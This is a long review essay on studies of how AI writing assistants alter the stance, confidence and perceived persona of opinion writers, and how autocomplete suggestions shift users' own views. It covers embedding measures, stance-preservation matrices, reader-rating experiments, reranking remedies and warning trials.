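Tweets are short and often ambiguous, so they may exaggerate the problem. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays about self-driving cars, which are closer to newspaper columns. Kashefi and colleagues had collected the essays in 2021, with each student revising a first draft after an expert commented on it. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so the revisions show how people responded to the comments without its help. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and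 claude-3.5-haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

The researchers measured the distance between the embeddings of each draft and its revision. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in scattered directions. The models' revisions moved the essays much further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where no human essay lay. When making general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and added 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives, whereas the students typically changed either by less than 5 per cent. Many uses of "I" and "we" disappeared, along with the arguments from experience that those words introduce.

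The distance between embeddings doesn't measure a change in stance, because an essay's embedding can move a long way when the essay becomes more formal but still argues for the same thing. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the shared direction is towards support for self-driving cars, but they base this on examples and did not count how many essays changed position.

The paper's boldest claim is that models alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar, as in the edit that turned a student's reason for doubting the cars into an argument for them. However, the grammar requests in the main analysis also included the expert's comments, many of which concerned claims, evidence and reasoning, so the model was given weaknesses in the argument to address as well as grammar to correct.

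The paper's appendix reports the types of request separately. On one of its two embedding scales, grammar requests without comments moved the essays by 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT, and grammar requests with comments moved them by 0.033 and 0.042. The request described as "minimal" in fact told the model to rewrite the essay and keep it to a similar length. On the other scale, again without comments, that request moved the essays by 0.347 for Gemini and 0.240 for GPT, compared with 0.039 and 0.051 for a grammar request. So a grammar request without comments left most essays close to where they started, while a request to rewrite moved them much further, even with a limit on length.

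Narrow instructions help in other genres too, though models don't follow them reliably. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing (2026)* took 200 edits that people had made to scientific abstracts and asked models to improve the same stretch of text. The models often changed whole sentences where the person had changed a word or phrase. Telling them to stay within the same scope reduced the overreach but did not end it. *Voice Under Revision (2026)* tested three models on personal stories and found that they pushed all 13 measured features of style in the same direction. Prompts to preserve the author's voice made the shifts smaller without changing their direction. Words such as "because" became rarer as the models replaced explicit reasoning with more abstract summary. In an opinion piece, that would affect the author's reasons as well as the style.

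### When the model writes most of the essay

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 Americans wrote from scratch, answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly selected 55 who could use gpt-4o-mini however they liked, and barred the other 45 from using AI. They classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who had generated less than 40 per cent of their text with the model, and the other 27 as heavy users. Another model, gpt-4o, then classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral.

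The share of essays that were neutral was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30 per cent of the unaided essays had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would have been about 51 per cent. Light users mostly asked the model for information or advice, and their essays resembled the unaided ones in content.

Randomisation made the 55 and the 45 comparable, but the heavy users then selected themselves from the 55, so this comparison is not randomised. People with no firm view about money and happiness may be more inclined to let a chatbot answer, and would have written more neutral essays anyway. The researchers sorted participants before analysing the essays, which prevented them from choosing convenient groups but did not remove the self-selection. They also did not ask participants for their opinion on the question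 beforehand, so a neutral essay might be what its author believed. "To some extent" is a sensible answer to that question.

The trial fits a plausible account of how the model behaves. When someone pastes in the question and asks for an essay, the model has no position to preserve and has to supply one. A survey of both sides is an obvious choice. This would be stance drift if the author had a view and didn't mention it. This behavior has little bearing on the case of a columnist who submits a finished draft against free buses.

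### From a label to an argument and back

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserved an assigned position when writing an argument. The task is closer to drafting from very short notes than to editing. A model received one of 112 debating propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five labels: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. It wrote an argument of at most 100 words to match the label, without quoting the label. In a fresh session, the same model read the argument and chose the label that fitted it best. The researchers repeated this a hundred times for each combination of label and proposition.

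They recorded the results for each proposition in a transition matrix, a grid with five rows for the labels given and five columns for the labels read back. The entry T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an argument written for label i is read as label j. In a perfect system the diagonal entries, where i and j are the same, would all be 1. The stance preservation rate is their average,

SPR = (T<sub>11</sub> + T<sub>22</sub> + T<sub>33</sub> + T<sub>44</sub> + T<sub>55</sub>) / 5

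averaged again over the 112 propositions. Guessing at random would give 0.2.

None of the nine models reached 0.7 with the standard prompts. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.686, followed by Llama-3.3-70B at 0.683 and Llama-4-Maverick at 0.673. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model tested, scored 0.593. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-A3B, gemma-3n-E4B and Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.51 and 0.57, and GPT-3.5-turbo came last at 0.438. These scores are averages across labels, and results for individual labels can differ widely, as they do for GPT-5.4.

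| Label given to GPT-5.4 | Same label read back | Stronger label on the same side | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | – | 0.4% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 7.6% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | – | 29.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | – | 1.8% |

The preservation rate counts all five labels equally, but columnists don't divide equally among them. On these figures, the models would almost always preserve a columnist's strong view but are more likely to change a mild one. Mild disagreement had the lowest success rate in six of the nine models, and mild agreement had the lowest in two. The ninth, Llama-4-Maverick, did worst on strong disagreement.

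In all nine models, mild stances became strong more often than strong ones became mild. Random misreading alone would not explain this, because it would turn strong labels into mild ones about as often as the reverse. Part of the reason may be that mildness is hard to convey in so little space. A hundred words of reasons for a higher fuel tax, with no room for doubts, look much like a firm supporter's case.

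A small follow-up with human readers shows that GPT-5.4 made errors in reading positions as well as in writing them. Nine people labelled 100 of its arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". By majority vote, they read all 20 arguments written for "disagree" as mild disagreement, as intended, while GPT-5.4 read all 20 as strong disagreement.

The arguments written for "agree" failed earlier, as the human majority judged all 20 to be against the proposition. One began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." GPT-5.4 had apparently written a moderate view of AI instead of moderate support for abandoning it. Liu and colleagues noticed more generally that models may confuse cautious support with opposition, and that reversals often occurred with propositions containing words such as "ban".

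This follow-up covers one unusually drastic proposition, so its proportions may not hold for others. It does show that the preservation rate combines two kinds of failure, in how a model writes the author's position and in how a model reads it. An author who drafts with AI for human readers needs to worry about the writing failures. The misreadings matter when people get the column through an AI summary, or when a developer uses one model to check whether another has preserved an author's stance.

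Several remedies barely changed GPT-4o-mini's rate, which started at 0.570. Shuffling the order of the labels, supplying worked examples, having the model name the stance before choosing a letter, and asking it to check its own answer all left the rate between 0.559 and 0.586. GPT-5.4 improved more. Asking it to check its work from the viewpoint of an impartial reviewer raised its rate from 0.593 to 0.637, and also giving it more computation for reasoning raised it to 0.775. Success on "agree" then rose to 72 per cent and on "disagree" to 67 per cent. But success on "neutral" fell to 61 per cent, lower than with no remedy, so an author who wanted to set out both sides would have been slightly worse off.

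### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in their tasks, starting texts and measures. Heavy AI use was associated with more neutral essays, drafting from a label produced stronger positions, and improving posts pushed them towards one side.

The task given to the model seems to matter most. Liao and colleagues provide the best evidence because they varied the request while keeping the text, a set of computer-science paragraphs, the same. Models softened between 3 and 11 per cent of the claims when asked to polish a paragraph, but between 14 and 33 per cent when asked to make it hold up under peer review or address a reviewer's likely concerns. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, also added far more qualifications than polishing did. The paragraphs were academic, but the pattern probably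 applies to opinion writing too. Asking for a column to be "harder to attack" is likely to soften the author's position, while asking for it to be "more engaging" is likely to strengthen it.

In the trial, people could ask for an essay without giving a position, whereas the prompt in the label experiment always specified a position and asked for an argument that matched it.

The starting text limits how a rewrite can shift its stance. A text already labelled "agree strongly" on a five-label scale cannot strengthen, so a sample of mild positions will show more strengthening than a sample of firm ones, even with the same assistant. The posts that Tsirtsis and colleagues used included jokes and hints, which a polished version tends to spell out. Opinion columnists usually state their position outright, which leaves less to spell out, but their columns may contain more qualifications that a rewrite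 could remove.

The studies also measure different things. The tweet study's average push, a, would be zero if a model made both sides more extreme by the same amount, so its results don't contradict a finding of polarisation. Its classifiers place every post on a line between "against" and "in favour", with no category for posts that take no side. The trial had such a category but relied on one model's judgement of each essay. The label experiment relied on a reader that exaggerates on at least one proposition.

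A text can become calmer in tone without becoming more neutral in position. In *CLEAR (2025)*, researchers had Llama 3.1 rewrite arguments and concluded that it tended towards a more neutral tone. Average sentiment barely changed, though, from 13.2 to 11.4 per cent positive, and sentiment is a poor guide to which side an argument supports. When models made general revisions to the student essays, positive words increased by 37 to 54 per cent and negative words by 24 to 38 per cent, so the essays became more emotional in both directions.

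Studies have produced contradictory results even for polishing. *Paper Pilot (2026)* reports a preliminary test in which two models, one of them GPT-4o-mini, polished invented scientific paragraphs. They strengthened the claims in all 45 cases, by deleting hedges or adding words such as "significantly". Rules that tied each revision to the evidence reduced this to between 60 and 63 per cent. Liao and colleagues found polishing almost harmless, but their main measures count added qualifications and weakened claims, so they would miss a deleted "perhaps". *Paper Pilot* counts added superlatives and lost hedges, so it would miss weakened claims. Both results could therefore be correct, and an author needs to know whether polishing has made a claim stronger or weaker.

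Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that readers thought writers of political paragraphs more opinionated when AI had helped them. That fits the label experiment better than the trial, and exaggerated machine reading can't be the reason because the readers were human. The difference may be that these writers were stating political opinions, while the essay writers were answering a general question about money. It is also unclear why GPT-5.4 so often failed to stay neutral when told to, if models are neutral by default. Machine reading accounts for part of this, since the human majority judged 15 of the 20 arguments about AI that it was told to keep neutral to be neutral, but the other five did take a side. Settling the matter would take a study that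 put the same opinion columns through all these tasks and had people score the results on one scale, which no study here did.

### What newer models change

Most of the models in these experiments are small, old or both. The student essay experiment and the trial used no model newer than gpt-5-mini. In the tweet study, gpt-5.6-luna reversed a post's position much less often than gemma-3-12b, but it still turned 18.8 per cent of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, and only 0.9 per cent of those in favour into posts against. Its few reversals on atheism slightly favoured atheism, unlike Gemma's. A bias measured in one model therefore does not reliably predict even the direction of the bias in another.

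Liao and colleagues tested more recent models and found that they differ more from one another than their release dates would suggest. They asked the models to make paragraphs hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra softened 38 per cent of the authors' claims and retracted nearly 8 per cent, meaning that it explicitly denied them or wrote that nobody had shown them to be true. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 per cent and retracted 0.4 per cent, and Grok 4.7 softened 17 per cent and retracted 1 per cent. Earlier GPT models softened fewer claims than GPT-6-astra and almost never retracted one.

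GPT-6-astra could leave claims alone. When it only polished the paragraphs, three times in a row, it retracted 0.2 per cent of the claims. The two doctoral students checked its retractions and found that most corrected something the authors had overstated, though in a column such a correction belongs in a query to the author.

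## What readers infer about the author, and why authors accept it

Text-based measures of drift compare a draft with its rewrite, but readers of a published column see only one version. From it they judge what the author thinks, how firmly, and what sort of person the author is. In *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected nearly three million ratings of this kind and ran four follow-up studies on warnings, remedies, trust and persuasion.

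### One writer, two paragraphs

The main study took place in June and July 2025. Its 1,501 writers were UK adults who matched the population closely in age, gender and race. Each gave an opinion on three political propositions from a pool of 100, which had equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning propositions. One proposition was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible.

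For each proposition, a writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then produced a paragraph from either the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The writer edited the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

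A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions, including the writer's stance, confidence, mood, education and income. Nobody mentioned AI to them. The main analysis left out the 15.7 per cent of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, so it covers only AI text that an author might plausibly have published.

AI help shifted readers' ratings on all 29 dimensions. On scales from 0 to 100, it made writers seem 4.3 points more extreme and 7.4 points more confident, and their paragraphs 9.0 points clearer. The largest shift was that paragraphs seemed 22.7 points more informative. Writers also seemed 9.5 points more optimistic and 3.2 points less angry, which is a drawback for columnists who want to sound angry. The odds of a reader placing the writer in a higher education bracket rose about fivefold, and the odds for a higher income bracket rose more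 than fourfold.

When AI help changes readers' impressions of a writer, the new impressions could be more accurate, for example if the writer has firm views but writes hesitantly. Röttger and colleagues checked this by comparing readers' ratings with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI help made readers less accurate.

The distortion shrank when the model had more of the author's text but did not disappear. Averaged over the 20 traits with 0–100 scales, it was 10.2 points when the model had only the agreement rating and 9.8 when it had the bullet points. When the model had the full paragraph, the distortion was 5.9 points if asked to "improve" the text and 4.5 if asked to "rewrite" it. Perhaps models are more likely to add things when asked to "improve" a text, since "rewrite" implies only new wording. These averages combine welcome changes, such as greater clarity,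 with unwelcome ones, so they don't measure how far the perceived stance moved in each case. The three models had nearly identical averages of 8.4, 8.4 and 8.3.

### Why clear prose sounds like a strong opinion

Paragraphs whose writers seemed extreme also tended to seem confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clear (0.52). The link with how knowledgeable the writer seemed was weaker, at 0.28. Suppose the resident who wants free buses had written:

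> We should scrap fares, because they raise less than a tenth of what the buses cost and make passengers queue at the ticket reader.

An assistant might turn this into:

> We should scrap bus fares. They raise less than a tenth of what the buses cost, and they cause queues at the ticket reader.

Both versions make the same claim, with the same strength and the same reasons. But the second sounds as if the author made up their mind long ago, and a reader could easily think they hold the opinion more strongly. An edit can therefore preserve everything the author asserts and still fail the condition that readers infer the same stance.

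The correlations alone don't establish that clarity makes a writer seem extreme, because people with strong opinions may write more clearly about them. Liao and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence from the opposite direction. After a model added qualifications to satisfy a reviewer, readers in their study found the paragraphs harder to read and thought the authors less certain. AI reviewers rated such rewrites as clearer, which is a reason not to let a model judge clarity for human readers.

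The way developers train models may have strengthened the association. They often train the main model to write answers that score well with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will rate highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one such reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters also marked hedged answers down but showed no preference for emphatic ones. Training on such scores would teach a model to delete "perhaps" rather than add "certainly", and many editors would say the deletion makes the text clearer.

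### Text that authors approve and effects they dislike

Writers edited the AI's paragraph in only 23 per cent of cases, and most of their edits were minor. In 63 per cent of cases they strictly preferred it to their own. They can't have preferred it to save effort, because they had already written their own. Writers who preferred the AI's paragraph said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

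The same writers also rated how acceptable they would find various effects of AI help, from 0 to 100, with 50 as the midpoint.

| Effect of AI help | Average shift in readers' ratings | Writers' average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer | +9.0 | 80.8 |
| More informative | +22.7 | 72.5 |
| More relevant | +8.3 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in politics | +4.3 | 35.0 |

So most writers objected to seeming more extreme, yet they routinely approved paragraphs that had this effect. They may have accepted it for the sake of clarity, or they may not have noticed it. Röttger and colleagues tried to find out which in a second study, where 669 new writers followed the same procedure. Most of them had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing and again before choosing. Depending on the group, the notice said that AI tends to make writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds, that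 it makes writing clearer and more relevant, or both.

None of the notices had a reliable effect. Writers who saw no notice edited 23.1 per cent of the AI's paragraphs and strictly preferred 57.8 per cent of them, and the groups that saw one did not differ significantly on either measure. Warnings have also failed to reliably protect authors' own attitudes from biased suggestions.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the writers' choices. This is convincing only if ignorance means not knowing that distortion can happen. A general warning doesn't identify the sentence that needs changing, so a writer could believe the warning and still find nothing wrong with the paragraph on the screen. The study also had fewer than 200 writers in each group, so it could have missed a small effect.

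### Instructing the model, then choosing among its drafts

The third study tested ways to fix the text instead of alerting the author. It involved 769 new writers and used only their bullet points, because bullet points had increased perceived extremity the most. Each writer worked with three versions of the assistant, one for each proposition: unchanged, with an extra instruction, and with a system for choosing among several drafts.

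A 113-word instruction told the model that AI help makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asked it not to distort the writer's stance. The assistant made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and even if it was real, most of the distortion remained.

The selection system, which Röttger and colleagues call reranking, relies on two reward models trained on readers' ratings from the main study. One reads a finished paragraph and predicts the stance that readers will attribute to its writer, from 0 to 100. The other reads only the bullet points and predicts the stance readers would have seen in the paragraph the writer would have produced alone. The assistant generates ten candidates and compares each one with that target. If s is the predicted stance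 of a candidate and t is the target, the comparison is

δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

The midpoint, 50, is neutral, so δ is positive when a candidate would seem more extreme than the writer's own text and negative when it would seem milder. The system picks the candidate with the smallest penalty, w × |δ|, where w is 0.688 if δ is positive and 0.448 otherwise. The weights reflect the shares of writers in the main study who objected to each kind of shift.

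Suppose the target is 70, which is 20 points from neutral. A candidate at 78 is 8 points too extreme, and its penalty is about 5.5. A candidate at 60 is 10 points too mild, but its penalty is only about 4.5, so the system ranks it higher. The formula wrongly gives no penalty to a candidate at 30, which is also 20 points from neutral but argues for the other side. A model given the writer's reasons is unlikely to produce such a paragraph, but comparing s with t directly would rule it out.

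Averaged over many writers, reranking reduced the increase in perceived extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, a cut of 54.6 per cent before rounding. But on new examples, the two reward models' predictions were off by an average of 6.2 and 9.3 points, about as much as the distortion they were meant to correct. An individual author could still receive a paragraph that badly misrepresented their views.

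Writers liked the more faithful paragraphs less. They strictly preferred the AI's version to their own in 58.9 per cent of cases with the unchanged assistant, but in 48.8 per cent with reranking. This is probably because readers' impressions of different traits are correlated. The paragraphs chosen for seeming less extreme also seemed less confident and less clear, and AI's boosts to perceived confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27 per cent. Across the other traits, reranking weakened AI's effect more on those more closely correlated with perceived extremity.

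Röttger and colleagues expect this trade-off to give developers little incentive to build less distorting assistants. They are probably right about general chatbots, whose developers want people to like the prose. But nearly half of the reranked paragraphs were still preferred to the writer's own, and the developer of a tool for columnists might reasonably accept a ten-point drop in preference to halve the distortion.

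### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies, in June 2026, tested whether AI help changes what readers do. In a trust game, 802 readers received 20p for each of four paragraphs and decided how much to give the author. The researchers told them that the gift would triple and that the author could return some of it, but every reader actually got back one and a half times what they gave. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more than writers without AI. In the persuasion test, 7,996 readers stated their views before and after reading. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the position in the text than the writers' own paragraphs did.

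Both tests used the 200 pairs of paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least. For the most distorted pairs, the advantage was 2.49 points in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. For the least distorted pairs, the advantage in trust was only 0.58 points, and there was no detectable advantage in persuasion.

Readers may have responded to better arguments, so the results don't show that sounding extreme wins trust. The researchers ranked the pairs by average distortion across all 20 scales, and AI had changed informativeness far more than stance. Many of the most distorted pairs probably began with a thin paragraph, to which the AI added reasons and detail. The results do show why an author might welcome the distortion, since a columnist wants to persuade readers.

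### Whether approval settles the matter

The writers in Röttger's study read the AI's paragraph, could change any word of it, and chose it over something they had written minutes before. One view is that this settles the matter. Authors know their own opinions best, and many of these writers said that the AI had expressed theirs better than they could. We hold politicians to every word of speeches that other people drafted, because they agreed to deliver them. By comparison, a stranger's feeling that someone sounds a bit extreme is a poor reason to interfere. An assistant that rejected a paragraph its author liked, because software had inferred a milder stance from some bullet points, would be putting its own guess above the author's judgement.

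The opposing view is that approval shows only that the author found nothing to object to. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an assistant that suggested sentences for one side. The interviewers replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Most writers had asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, and some had accepted anything that didn't contradict them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but took up critical points because they "weren't wrong". Another noticed that they had moved away from a neutral stance and was fine with it, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back".

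"Not wrong" is a low standard for an opinion piece. The resident who wants free buses could agree that the council's budget is tight, that drivers need paying and that a trial would be prudent. A column made of such sentences would contain nothing the resident disputes, but it would no longer be a case for free buses. Authors may not apply even this standard consistently. Some of Bhat's participants took the polished prose as a sign that the assistant knew the subject, and after a few good suggestions some began accepting new ones without reading to the end. The researchers used an old model and deliberately made it one-sided, so the interviews are better evidence of how people approve text than of how often ordinary assistants mislead them.

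People sometimes endorse a position opposite to their own. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked 113 voters to rate 12 political statements, then secretly covered their answers with altered ones (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). When asked to explain some of the altered answers, the voters corrected only 22 per cent of them, and 92 per cent of the voters accepted a total score that put them in the opposing political camp. Those who called themselves politically engaged were no better at noticing the changes.

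The same trick works with unfamiliar text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI answers and sometimes showed them the rejected one as their choice. They failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, but 40 per cent of the participants showed some sign of awareness, which suggests that people notice more than they report. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found another hint of this when they repeated the political version in Argentina, in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Voting intentions did not change, unlike in Sweden, but people were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't spotted the change. An author who clicks "accept" may likewise have a doubt that the button gives them no way to express.

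These experiments depended on deception, so they are a harsh comparison for Röttger's writers, who knew which paragraph was theirs. Their approval deserves more weight than that of a voter defending a forged questionnaire. An author's approval is enough to make the author responsible for the text, but it is much weaker evidence that readers will understand the author correctly. Authors already know what they think, so they can't read their own column as a stranger would. When readers' judgments were compared with writers' own answers, readers misjudged writers more after reading AI text that the writers had been free to correct.

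### Higher stakes and newer models

All of Röttger's participants were in the UK, and the writers answered questions that someone else had chosen, which they rated as moderately important (a median of 65 out of 100). A columnist picks the subject, has a reputation to protect and might check each sentence more carefully. Regular readers also know a columnist's earlier work, so one unusually forceful paragraph may not change their opinion of the author much.

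Higher stakes don't guarantee closer reading, though. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave participants with relevant expertise a financial incentive to edit abstracts until reviewers would accept them. When participants didn't know where an abstract came from, they edited AI-written ones less than human-written ones and found them more readable, except that those with doctorates edited the AI's text more. This suggests expertise may help where money does not, but the participants were improving summaries of research, not defending their own opinions.

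The models that wrote the paragraphs were all available by mid-2025, and the 2026 tests of trust and persuasion reused paragraphs from the main study. Belem and colleagues tested some newer models, including GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemini 3.1, on sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. Most were one and a half to two times as likely to raise a sentence's certainty as to lower it. Instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. Repeated paraphrasing made it worse for the medical sentences. A version of Claude 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of them after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. An author who repeatedly asks an assistant to polish the same text may therefore sound more certain each time.

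Newer models could also mislead readers in the other direction. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6-astra to prepare paragraphs for review, it softened many claims. If a columnist made a similar request, readers could find the piece hard to read and its author unsure.

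## How suggestions change what the author believes

Rewriting can misstate an author's opinion without changing it, but sentence completion may also change the opinion itself. Suppose the resident who wants free buses accepts a suggested line about cutting fares gradually, and by the last paragraph has come to prefer gradual cuts. The text now matches the resident's opinion, so the resident would find nothing wrong when checking it for accuracy.

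### A debate about social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on this, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on an imitation of Reddit, writing at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society, and for the other, that it was bad.

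A separate panel labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Few participants let the assistant write everything, and on average they wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Haste accounts for some of the effect, which was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers were still more likely to argue for the assistant's position.

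Participants' attitudes moved less than their writing. In a survey a few minutes later, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, while the writing shifted by about 0.5. So participants evidently wrote some things that matched the assistant's slant without coming to believe them.

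Most participants called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Among participants whose view the assistant argued against, 30 per cent noticed that it was lopsided, compared with only 10 per cent of those it agreed with. A columnist may therefore be less likely to notice a slant that favours their own side.

The experiment covered only one topic, which the researchers chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it. They also didn't ask for opinions beforehand, in case stating one committed people to it. They asked at the end what participants had believed at the start, and found that the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people apparently remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. And because the suggestions contained arguments, participants might have changed their minds simply by reading them, as they would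 after reading a leaflet.

### Standardised tests, fracking and the death penalty

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed several of these gaps in two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. One group wrote alone. Another had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing and to suggest phrases of about 24 words. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. A survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the purpose of the study.

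On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who had written alone. That average difference could mean about half the group moved one step, for example from "not sure" to mild support. The autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list.

About 30 per cent of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. They selected themselves by refusing the suggestions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the people who wrote alone. But this probably makes their shift more striking, because they were probably more sceptical of testing than average to begin with. The assistant favoured testing, and in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions.

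The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, which made it harder for people to repeat their earlier answers from memory. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who began an essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal with "In my view". The assistant continued that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Compared with their earlier answers, participants who wrote with the assistant had moved towards its side, while those who wrote without it had not moved.

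Awareness of the AI's influence was as low as in 2023. About three quarters of participants who had the AI's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking.

### Why a warning didn't help

The second experiment also tested whether people could resist the influence if they knew about it. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, a member of the team, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). Williams-Ceci found this surprising, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

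One possible reason is that a warning about misinformation gives readers something to look for, such as a false claim or a dubious source. A suggestion about the Eighth Amendment contains an argument that many lawyers have made in good faith, so a participant checking it for errors could find none and carry on. The slant lies in the arguments the assistant never suggested, which nobody can spot by checking the ones on the screen. Pop-up notices about distorted text also did not change what writers approved in a study by Röttger and colleagues.

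People who are told afterwards that the suggestions were biased have already written an essay in their own name, with their own examples, and may have no way of knowing how they would have answered without the assistant. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might have to appear beside each biased suggestion as the author reads it. That would require software that can recognise a biased suggestion, and a developer who had such software could fix the suggestion instead.

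### Judging suggestions before thinking is finished

The interviews by Bhat and colleagues give some idea of what happens after a writer pauses and before they type again. In classical accounts of writing, an author searches memory for something to say and then finds words for it. The writers interviewed had begun this way, recalling friends they had made during the pandemic or a spouse's quarrels over politics. But when they stopped to compose the next thought, the assistant suggested a sentence. "I'm not in my head thinking," one of them said. "I'm reading." Another tried to type fast enough to keep the assistant from interrupting.

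Once the assistant suggested a sentence, many writers stopped asking what they thought about social media and asked only whether they agreed with the sentence, which is easier. Those who accepted a suggestion often personalised it. One took a general line about connecting people around the world and added a personal story to explain why it was true. The story was real and the writer believed it, but the assistant had chosen the point it supported.

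Suggestions could influence even writers who refused them. Two writers who disliked what the assistant offered wrote rebuttals, so they still wrote about the topics it had raised. Another argued that the assistant hadn't influenced them, since they hadn't used some of its suggestions. Stanley Druckenmiller defended his *Wall Street Journal* op-ed in a similar way, saying that he had rejected many of the AI's suggestions and that the message was his own (Requarth, 2026, *Feels like thinking*). The message may well have been his own, but rejecting suggestions is poor evidence of that, because attitudes shifted even among people who rejected all of them.

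Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The logs add detail about the same participants but are not a second demonstration of the effect. People with an assistant accepted about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner. Much of the time they saved on typing seems to have gone into reading suggestions, which were on screen for around 110 seconds of a session of about 250 seconds.

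The researchers sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and contact with friends. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. Even when the researchers counted only words that participants typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association must arise because autocomplete continues what the author has just written, so someone who types "bullying" will get suggestions about bullying. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, so what participants already had in mind can't explain why those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those who wrote alone.

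Choosing the topics of an opinion piece is a large part of choosing its position. A resident who spends a column on the council's budget will end up with a different argument from one who spends it on queues at the ticket reader, even if both began with the same opinion and wrote every word themselves.

### Three explanations for the change

Williams-Ceci told Dolan about three mental processes that might explain the shift, though she and her colleagues did not design their experiments to identify the process responsible. All three come from older research in which psychologists altered what people wrote or said and found that their attitudes changed to match.

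| Explanation | How the opinion changes | Who should change most |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Having written something they don't believe makes authors uncomfortable, so they adjust the belief | People who wrote against their own view and felt free not to |
| Self-perception | Authors infer what they think from what they have written | People with no firm view beforehand |
| Biased scanning | One side's arguments come to mind more easily afterwards | People who gave the suggestions the most thought, whether or not they accepted them |

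The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits biased scanning best, since biased scanning requires only that authors think about the suggestions. The other two explanations remain possible because the suggestions also affected the sentences people typed themselves. An author could infer an opinion from those sentences, or feel uneasy about them, as easily as with accepted text.

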